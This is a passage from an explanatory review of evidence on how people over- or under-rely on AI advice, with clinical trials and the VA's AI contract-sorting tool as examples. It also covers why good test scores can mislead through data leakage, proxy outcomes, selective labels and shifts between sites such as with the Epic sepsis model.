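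Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. Doctors who couldn't see the suggestion must have made the same mistake independently, so the 17-point difference is a better estimate of over-trust than the full 55.8%. With so few consultations, that difference could be due to chance (*P* = 0.09). One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

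Not every error that a person shares with a model is automation bias. This caution applies to *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), which also did not collect participants' answers before they saw the AI recommendations. In the study, 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, read 21 short cases with AI recommendations, and 11 of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones.

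Before they learned which recommendations were wrong, the clinicians rated their trust in those about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than their trust in the right ones. They evidently noticed that something was wrong, yet they still accepted half of the bad advice. So even if a survey finds that an institution's staff are suitably wary of a model, they may still accept its mistakes. The participants came from an online panel and judged fictional patients, so the exact rates may not apply to a clinic.

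### People who relied too little

Not all experts defer to AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". The dermatologists then saw an AI rating and could change their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate, and it was right on 19 of the 24 images.

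The dermatologists followed the AI's correct advice in only 10% of the cases where it would have corrected them. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 85.6% of cases. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, but they would have reached 79% by copying the AI every time. The scoring slightly overstates their reluctance to change, because it counted dermatologists who moved towards the AI's rating without crossing the cut-off as unmoved. But on average they moved only about a tenth of the way to the AI's rating. Those who reported more trust in the system followed more of its correct advice, but also more of its wrong advice.

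The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so although this looks like algorithm aversion, the dermatologists might treat a colleague's opinion the same way. They also had no feedback until the end, so they could not learn that the AI was more accurate than they were.

Sánchez reports a similar failure to benefit from good advice in a trial where 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access helped so little. The physicians may have asked the model poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

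Some experiments also find that people use AI well. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 AI-assisted readings by pathologists. In 9.1% of them, a wrong diagnosis became right with AI. Accuracy fell in 0.6%, and only 12 readings (0.2%) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. These results are reassuring about the overall effect, but they are weaker evidence about over-trust, because the 0.2% is a share of all readings rather than of those where the AI was wrong. If the AI had been wrong in only 100 readings, 12 adoptions would mean that pathologists accepted its errors 12% of the time.

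Experiments on public officials are rarer. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human. But in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, the researchers found no such pattern. That experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relying on an algorithm had treated families unfairly. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

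### The Veterans Affairs contract review

In February 2025, President Trump gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, had about 76,000. The news organisation ProPublica reported in June that officials had used an AI tool to sort them. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, finished the first version of the tool on his second day at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk.

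ProPublica also obtained the tool's code and instructions, which show how it worked:

1. It gave an older general-purpose language model the first 10,000 characters of a contract, or about 2,500 words.
2. The model extracted details such as the contract's number and value.
3. In a second pass over the same text, the model decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. The main test was whether it directly supported patient care.

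The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct figures were in public databases. It flagged internet service for VA offices and the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. It had failed to extract any information about the lift contract but still produced a fluent justification for cancelling it. Lavingia's team adjusted the instructions after earlier errors, but ProPublica found such adjustments only where the tool had flagged too few contracts.

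The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica identified at least two dozen that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. Lavingia told ProPublica that people reviewed every contract before cancellation and that VA staff corrected the wrong values. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he said. The VA told ProPublica that contract experts and senior leaders conducted a "careful and methodical" review. Fierce Healthcare's *VA terminates 585 'non-mission-critical or duplicative' contracts* reports that the department also said these experts could stop a cancellation they thought would harm veterans.

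It is uncertain how much protection this review gave. VA employees told ProPublica that they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited each justification to 255 characters, but both limits predate Lavingia's tool. The VA's inspector general examined the cancellations in a September 2026 report. Heckman (2026), in *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, reports that the reviews were hurried but generally met the requirements for ending contracts. According to Mordowanec (2026), in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*, the VA ended 435 of the 2,210 contract actions that the inspector general examined and either reinstated or never ended the other 1,775.

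Staff therefore did not cancel everything on a list. But the inspector general's inquiry covered cancellations from January 2025, two months before the tool existed, so these totals cannot show how often staff rejected the tool's recommendations. The case does not prove automation bias among the reviewers. The clearer failure came earlier, when officials used an untested tool to decide which contracts needed defending.

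Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies government use of AI, discusses the case in The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*. He argues that agencies should validate a tool before relying on it, and that they can do so when the tool performs a specific task repeatedly. Sorting contracts seems to be such a task. Procurement and medical staff could have judged a few hundred contracts themselves and compared their decisions with the tool's, which would probably have exposed the wrong values within days.

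### Is a human reviewer enough?

The VA's defence is a common one: a model's errors matter less because a person makes the final decision. Some laws also require human oversight. For a reviewer to be a sufficient safeguard, though, several things have to be true:

1. The reviewer sees the cases in which the model is wrong.
2. The reviewer can recognise the error with the time and information available.
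3. The reviewer acts on any doubts.
4. The reviewer removes more errors than they add.

Reviewers often see only what the model flags. In the earlier loan example, an officer who reviewed every flag would see none of the 200 future defaulters the model missed. Even when people look at every case, as the breast-screening readers did, the lack of a flag can make them less likely to find a problem. Some errors also can't be detected from any single case. Sánchez points out that clinicians see a model's alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge from them whether its probabilities are accurate across a population.

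A reviewer may not know enough to recognise an error. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions that Chanda and colleagues recorded. In 44 of these, the physician's own first answer was also wrong, and none of the 44 ended with a right answer. Reviewers who ignored CORA completely would have caught only about half of its errors. Lack of time makes this worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check.

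People also don't always act on their doubts about a model. The clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they trusted them less and lost points for accepting them. In a workplace, overruling a model may mean extra paperwork, or blame if the model was right, so people could easily have less incentive to do it than the clinicians in the study had.

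Finally, reviewers can overrule a model when it is right. The counts from Chanda and colleagues make it possible to compare the two effects:

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's 92 errors but gave a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right. CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for physicians who used it and 70.8% for physicians alone. On these questions, human review made the final answers less accurate than accepting all of CORA's answers would have.

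This result does not justify removing the physicians. The questions came from public multiple-choice tests, where language models do well. A Llama 4 model, from the same family as the one the physicians used, got only 62% right on open-ended questions from recent case reports with the same retrieval system. Doctors can also examine real patients and order tests. But other trials have also found that adding a person does not automatically improve on the model. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. Physicians and AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone.

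Review seems to work best when a model's output is easy to check. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, with 44% fewer readings. Sánchez attributes this to radiologists being able to check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, though the trial did not test that explanation. Checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

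So the argument doesn't hold in general, though human reviewers can still be a useful safeguard in particular settings. An institution that relies on them should be able to say how often they overrule the model and how often they are right when they do. Sánchez proposes monitoring how often clinicians disagree with a system, but notes that nobody has yet shown that this predicts safety. A low rate of disagreement could mean that the model is excellent or that clinicians aren't checking its results.

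### Explanations, training and displayed uncertainty

The most popular remedy is to show people a model's reasons so that they can notice when the reasons are bad, but the evidence for this is mostly disappointing. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that when a language model gave physicians a biased answer, showing them its written reasoning did not reduce the answer's effect on them.

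Citations can make over-trust worse. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they saw support in the sources, compared with 34% if they saw none. When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases (35%) if they saw support, compared with 23 of 25 (92%) if they saw none. These numbers are small, and the physicians' ratings may partly reflect that CORA had already persuaded them. Citations were still a reasonable guide on average, since CORA was right more often when its sources seemed to support it. But when a wrong answer seems supported, a physician who checks the sources becomes more confident in a mistake.

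There is less evidence on training. The physicians in Pakistan were misled despite 20 hours of training, but every participant received it, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. Feedback on individual answers looks more promising. In the dot-colour experiment by Li and Steyvers, people learned within fifty rounds to discount an overconfident AI. But the clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study got feedback after every case and still accepted half of the wrong advice overall. Feedback may teach people how reliable a model is in general without helping them spot which answers are wrong.

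Dratsch suggested in an interview with the RSNA, a radiology society, that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. This can help only if the probabilities are calibrated and differ between right and wrong answers. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues showed 94 radiographers and students X-rays with heatmaps of the areas that influenced an AI, followed by its diagnosis and percentage confidence. The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. Its feedback generally improved participants' accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong or when students looked at X-rays that showed an injury or disease.

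The best result so far comes from a warning that did not depend on the model's own confidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

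The trial tested all these cues together, so it does not show which of them worked. The researchers also planted the errors, which other models may catch more easily than the mistakes that language models make naturally and often share. If all three raters made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would be green, and physicians who had learned to rely on it might check the advice less carefully than before.

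## What a good test score does and does not establish

Developers often offer a good test score as a reason to rely on a model. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The model scored well on held-out data.
2. The held-out data were independent of the data that went into building the model.
3. The recorded outcome is the outcome that matters.
4. The model's users will meet similar cases.
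5. Therefore, they can rely on its results.

The score is evidence only for the first premise, and it can be unreliable evidence when the outcome is rare. Across ten test sets, Camacho's simulated classifier had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.86 when 30% of the cases were positive, but between 0.77 and 0.89 when only 1% were. Margins of error often understate this uncertainty. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, examined 2,047 public datasets using cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and uses each part once as the test set. Margins calculated in the usual way should have contained the model's true performance 95% of the time but did so only about 55% of the time.

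### Leakage between building and testing

Data leakage occurs when a developer builds or tests a model with information that would not be available in real use. It usually makes the test score too high.

Suppose an analyst has records of 20 borrowers and 1,000 yes-or-no variables generated by coin flips, so none of them can predict default. By luck alone, about 21 of the variables will match the outcome for at least 15 of the 20 borrowers. The analyst keeps those variables and picks ten of the borrowers at random as a test set. On average, each kept variable will match at least 75% of the test outcomes, so a worthless model will look useful. If the analyst had set the test borrowers aside first and chosen variables using only the other ten, the chosen variables would have matched 50% of the test outcomes on average.

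Other leaks don't depend on the order of the steps. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes eight types of leakage. In one example, a model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. In another, researchers wanted to predict gene mutations in new patients but trained and tested the model on different observations of the same patients.

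Kapoor and Narayanan also collected 20 papers documenting such errors in 17 fields, from radiology to computer security. These papers identified 329 affected papers, a count revised to 294 in the published survey (2023). By May 2024, their running list at Princeton University had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. The list cannot show how common leakage is overall, because it covers only fields where someone has looked for it, and the rates in those fields vary widely. One review found problems in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers, while another found them in 156 of 171 papers on predicting legal decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan write in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a post on AI as Normal Technology, that they suspect the total is a vast underestimate.

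Kapoor and Narayanan also re-analysed four papers on predicting civil wars from leading political science journals, which had reported that complex machine-learning models did better than logistic regression. All four had leakage, and once they corrected it, the complex models did not do substantively better. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, and a supervisor who receives only a validation report could not find such errors either.

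### How much leakage matters

Some leaks barely change the test score. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) reports 600 paired tests on eight datasets. Each test compared a correct procedure with one that contained a single leak.

| Leak | Average rise in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Replacing each category with its average outcome before the split | 2.4 points |
| Choosing variables before the split | 1.9 points |
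| Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data | 1.5 points |
| Rescaling variables with all the data | about 0 |
| Filling in missing values with all the data | about 0 |

Roth likewise found that rescaling and similar steps changed AUROC by at most 0.005, while choosing among models by their test scores raised it by about 0.04.

The leak at the top of the table is easy to overlook. A lender might replace each borrower's postcode with the default rate in that postcode. If the rate includes the test borrowers and a postcode has only two borrowers, half the rate comes from the outcome the model is supposed to predict. When Sharma tried this with random categories, AUROC rose by 5.9 points with about two cases per category, but by only 0.6 points with fifty.

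A variable recorded after the outcome can do much more damage. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, predicted deaths in hospital with an AUROC of 0.976, using only the diagnostic codes that hospitals finalise for billing after a patient leaves. The codes included "brain death" and "cardiac arrest", so the inputs partly revealed the outcome. The researchers had separated the training and test cases by date and kept patients in the training data out of the test set, so a careful split does not prevent this error. They then reviewed 92 published models that predicted events during a hospital stay, all built on versions of the same public database, and found that 37 of them used codes from that same stay, although the database carries explicit warnings against doing so.

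Extremely high scores should therefore arouse suspicion. *When Administrative Networks Fail* describes a model of student dropout that scored a perfect 1.00 before its developers found that its inputs included each student's later enrolment status and a graduation flag. The 2025 study then reported an F1 score of about 0.94, a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. Most leaks are harder to notice because they do not produce a perfect score.

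As an easy check, Camacho recommends shuffling the outcomes at random and rerunning the entire procedure. The model should then do no better than chance. If it still scores well, as it would in the coin-flip example, the procedure is leaking. But shuffling would not expose the billing codes, because it also breaks the link between each code and the patient's death. For that problem, Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the moment of prediction in advance and checking whether each variable was known by then.

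Even data from a different study may not be independent. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes a software package for detecting leakage, reports near-identical samples in separate public studies, probably because some patients or samples appeared in more than one. A supervisor who assembles a test set from public sources needs to search for such duplicates first.

### When the records measure something else

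A flawless test shows only how well a model predicts the recorded outcome. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures what people take it to mean.

The best-known failure of construct validity in this field comes from American health care. Health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex medical needs. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients.

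In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients who scored in the top 3% were automatically identified for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A larger test against the same cost records would not have exposed the problem, because the mistake was using cost as a measure of need.

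Adding information about each patient can make such a model worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models to predict costs from a synthetic version of the same patient data. One used 150 variables, including past costs and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

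Their mathematical result explains how this can happen. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y′* the recorded stand-in, *X* the variables already in the model and *Z* a variable that the developer might add. Adding *Z* makes predictions of *Y* worse on average if, among cases with the same *X*, *Z* is positively correlated with *Y′* but negatively correlated with *Y*, or the reverse. (This version of the result assumes that the prediction is linear in *Z*.)

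Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there was more likely to lead to an arrest. If the area has little effect on behaviour, its resident is also less likely to offend again, but more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will use the address to give that person a higher risk score. This will improve the model's test score, because the test outcomes are also arrests.

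Developers can measure how *Z* relates to arrests but not how it relates to unreported crimes. They have to make an assumption about the second relationship or collect better outcome data, at least for a sample.

Expert judgments can also be imperfect substitutes for the correct answer. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* describes models trained to reproduce clinicians' diagnoses. The paper does not treat high accuracy as proof of correct diagnosis, because clinicians often miss conditions such as delirium and depression in older people. A model that learned to miss the same conditions would score well, because the test counts the clinicians' diagnoses as correct.

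Construct validity can sometimes be established. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that visibly changes the retina. A model that reads retinal photographs has a clearly defined target, and ophthalmologists can supply the reference diagnoses. Graders sometimes disagree, but there is good reason to think the images contain the information the model needs.

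### Outcomes that nobody observed

Sometimes the records contain the right outcome for only some people. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if a judge grants release. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels.

*Hidden Tails* (2026) shows how much data can be missing, using public records from LendingClub, an American online lender. The records for 2012 contain 390,644 applications. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and rejected the other 337,277 applications. The default rate among borrowers was 16%. Among all applicants, it could have been anywhere from 2%, if everyone rejected would have repaid, to 89%, if none of them would have. The true figure is surely well inside that range, but the records alone are not enough to narrow it down.

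LendingClub issued no loans on applications with a recorded credit score below 660, which made up 46% of the total. No test on its past loans could show whether a model works for those applicants.

Data on accepted applicants can be misleading even about rejected applicants with the same recorded details. Suppose loan officers approved low-income applicants only if they had a wealthy guarantor, but never recorded the guarantor. The low-income borrowers in the data would repay reliably, so a model fitted to them would predict that other low-income applicants would repay too. It would do well on held-out loans, because those low-income borrowers also had guarantors, but badly once the bank used it to approve applicants without one. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that learning only from accepted cases can lead to a model arbitrarily far from the right one when decisions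 also affect later behaviour.

Lenders have long tried to estimate the missing outcomes of rejected applicants with methods called reject inference. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind these methods in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) adds that rejected applicants come from a different part of the data, to which popular tree-based models cannot extrapolate. The most direct solution is to grant a small random sample of the loans that the bank would normally refuse. This costs money, but it shows whether those borrowers repay, which no statistical correction can do.

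### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Anyone who relies on a test score also assumes that users will meet cases like those in the test, which is sometimes false. Kapoor and Narayanan cite research on diagnosing autism that left out borderline cases. Clinics can't leave these out, and they are often the hardest to diagnose. Even when the cases look similar, the model may be relying on something in the test data that will be missing in actual use.

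Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on an unintended cue that correlates with the outcome in the data. Suppose a developer collects chest X-rays from 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals. At the first, 300 of the patients have pneumonia, and at the second, only 20 do. Each hospital's machine puts a different mark in the corner of its images. A model that ignores the lungs and scores every image with the first hospital's mark above every image with the second's would have an AUROC of 0.76, counting ties as half.

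Testing on a random half of the images would not reveal the problem, because both halves would contain the same marks and roughly the same share of pneumonia patients from each hospital. The held-out AUROC would also be about 0.76. Testing each hospital separately would reveal the problem, since the model gives every image from the same hospital the same score and its AUROC would be 0.5.

Mukundan and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which pneumonia models performed differently from one hospital to another and could use information about the hospital. Other shortcuts are harder to anticipate. In one of the models that Ramadan and colleagues trained on billing codes, a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important variable for predicting death. They suggest this is because clinicians document minor problems when a patient is stable.

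Random splits can also hide the effects of change over time. If a bank trains and tests a model on loans from the same years, the test doesn't show how the model would perform if the economy changed afterward. Roth compared random splits with splits by date and found that random splits raised AUROC by an average of 0.023 on datasets with real changes over time. This is a rough estimate because only 14 datasets had verified dates. Camacho suggests leaving a gap between the training and test data as long as the model will run without an update. A bank that refits its model every two years would then test it on loans made two years after the training data end.

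How demanding a test should be depends on what the developer claims. Camacho notes that two groups of patients from the same hospital may be enough to validate a model that only that hospital will use. A developer who wants to sell the model more widely needs evidence from other hospitals, where it may well perform worse.

### The validity case

Mukundan and colleagues sort these problems into three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether the output means what people say it means. Internal validity is whether the evidence supports the claimed relationship in the setting researchers studied. Leakage, shortcuts and selective labels can all undermine internal validity. External validity is whether the evidence also supports the relationship for the people, places and times where an institution will use the model.

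They propose that institutions prepare a "validity case" for each important claim that they base on a model. The institution would state the claim, explain how it measured the outcome and whose outcomes are missing, and address other explanations for the model's success. It would also have to justify applying the evidence to its own users, name who answers challenges from affected people, and specify what changes would require a new assessment. An assessor would then reach one of four findings:

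| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning or measurement | Reformulate or withdraw it |
| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is insufficient | Get better evidence, narrow the use or withhold reliance |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, with monitoring and enforceable restrictions |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions |

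In the main example, an employer wants to reject job applicants automatically if a model predicts that they will leave within a year. The model did well when tested on past employees, and managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The assessor would make the employer withdraw that claim, because people also leave jobs over bad working conditions or better offers. The assessor would also delay automatic rejection, because the test covered only people the employer had hired and did not show that rejecting low scorers would improve recruitment.

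More data of the same kind would not settle the question of diligence. Mukundan and colleagues show this with a simple formula. If *o* is everything the employer can observe and *z* is a hidden quality such as diligence, any model of the two has the form

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Unlimited data would reveal p(o) exactly, but without further assumptions they would not constrain q, the link between the observations and the hidden quality. Disease statistics have the same problem. A thousand recorded cases could mean 2,000 infections of which doctors detected half, or 10,000 of which they detected a tenth. To tell these apart, researchers need a different kind of evidence, such as tests on a random sample of the population.

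The validity case requires an institution to state what it is claiming, which a test score alone does not. Its weakness is that its findings depend heavily on the assessor. Mukundan and colleagues set no universal accuracy threshold because the right standard depends on the claim and the harm from errors. Two competent assessors could therefore reach different findings on the same evidence. They acknowledge that the proposal still needs empirical testing, including on this point, and that completing a template does not by itself provide assurance.

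### Does a useful prediction need an explanation?

Many people who build predictive models would object that this asks too much, because a prediction can be useful even if nobody knows why it works. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe a widely shared view that developers can give an algorithm all available data and let it find what helps, without any theory of causes. Mukundan and colleagues accept part of this view, since a symptom helps a doctor diagnose a disease without causing it.

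The objection is right about forecasts of the recorded outcome, for cases from the same source and under the same conditions as the test data. A lender that wants to know how many of next month's borrowers will default doesn't need to know why its model works, provided it has tested the model on recent borrowers and will approve loans in the same way. Even the X-ray model that reads only the hospital's mark could help a supplier decide where to send antibiotics, although it could not help a doctor decide which patients need them.

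But the objection does not protect claims about what a prediction reveals about a person. Suppose a university predicts students' performance from an admissions test and treats the weight on the test as a measure of how much academic potential matters. If the quality of a student's school also affects performance, leaving it out changes the weight:

b₁ = β₁ + β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

Here X₁ is the test score, X₂ is school quality, β₁ and β₂ are their weights in a model that includes both, and b₁ is the weight on the test score when the university leaves school quality out. If β₁ is 0.3, β₂ is 0.4 and the covariance of X₁ and X₂ divided by the variance of X₁ is 0.5, then b₁ is 0.5, and two-fifths of the test score's apparent effect comes from school quality. The forecast may still be good, but the university would be wrong to read a low score only as a sign of limited capacity to learn.

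An accurate forecast also does not show that acting on it will help. The health systems that Obermeyer and colleagues studied wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. They assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, which turned a question about the effect of treatment into one about prediction. That assumption may be reasonable, but some very sick patients might gain little from the programme while healthier ones gain a lot. Predicting need more accurately would not identify those patients.

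A randomised trial can show whether using a model improves outcomes, even if no one understands how the model works. But the result applies only to the outcome the trial measured and the combination of model, staff and working practices it tested. As Mukundan and colleagues point out, a trial in which AI summaries save doctors time does not show that the summaries are safe. If doctors in a trial corrected the model's mistakes, the trial's success is not evidence that the model would be safe without their corrections.

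## Whether performance carries over to new places

A model can pass every check on its original data and still do worse at another hospital or bank. The patients or customers may differ, the outcome may be rarer, staff may record information in other ways, and people may respond differently to the model's output.

### The effect of outcome frequency

Suppose a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity for a disease, and two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients. The disease is five times as common at the first hospital.

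| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 80 / 170 = 47% | 16 / 114 = 14% |

As with the loan model, a flag means less where the outcome is rarer. If *p* is the frequency of the outcome, the general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

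A flag multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 8 here. The odds rise from 1:9 to 8:9 at Hospital A and from 1:49 to 8:49 at Hospital B.

A hospital that knows how common the disease is among its patients can estimate the model's positive predictive value there from the developer's figures for sensitivity and specificity. This works only if those figures hold at the hospital, and often they don't. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guideline for researchers, warns that places with very different outcome frequencies may also have different kinds of patients.

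### Different people, records and responses

A model can rank patients by risk more easily when they differ a lot from one another. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested one model throughout Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The model's AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Emergency patients have anything from sprained ankles to organ failure, while nearly everyone in intensive care is very ill, so the model's scores for them are closer together.

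When a model is used in a new place, its probabilities usually lose more accuracy than its rankings. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of a model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 in 24 groups of hospital patients from 16 countries. On average, there were 65 deaths for every 100 the model predicted. For a new group of patients, the researchers' 95% range was 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted, so a hospital adopting the model could not have known whether the model's estimates would be too high or too low.

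A model's weights depend on how staff at the original site took and recorded their measurements. In one ovarian cancer study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20%, depending on the clinician. Clinicians who reported high rates had asked more thoroughly, and not all clinicians agreed on what counted as hormonal therapy. Lenders could easily have the same problem if one records a missed payment after 30 days and another after 90. Even better records can make a model perform worse, because its developer fitted it to the poorer ones.

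Equipment can have a similar effect. A model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78 on held-out images. When researchers compared only patients of similar age, weight and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the images on details such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The model might be of little use to a hospital with one scanner and a different way of ordering X-rays.

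Finally, people respond to models in different ways. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients at each of two hospitals a 30% risk of a complication. At the first hospital, staff ignore the model and 30 patients have the complication. At the second, staff act on the warnings and prevent half the cases, so only 15 patients have it. A simple comparison of predictions with outcomes would make the model look badly overconfident at the second hospital, even though its warnings helped staff prevent 15 complications.

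### Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model

The best-documented example of these problems is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell at first whether a patient has it. Epic Systems, an American company with about 41% of the market for hospital records software, built the model, which repeatedly scores each patient from 0 to 100 during their stay. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated version 1 with data from 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

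In an early outside test, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), Bennett, Russell and colleagues found a slightly lower AUROC of 0.73 across 8,206 hospital stays in Colorado. One of the researchers worked for Epic. Of the patients flagged, 44% had sepsis. The score typically reached the alert threshold seven hours after staff had drawn blood for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

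The first large independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, appeared in 2021, when hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model. Across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, the model's AUROC was 0.63. It flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics, so few of the correct alerts could have improved treatment.

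Sepsis was more common in Colorado (18% of stays) than in Michigan (7%), which explains part of the difference in performance. If sepsis had been as common in Michigan as in Colorado, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a positive predictive value of about 30% instead of 12%.

Measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and they excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.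 Another study of version 1, which Dutta and colleagues cite, used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range.

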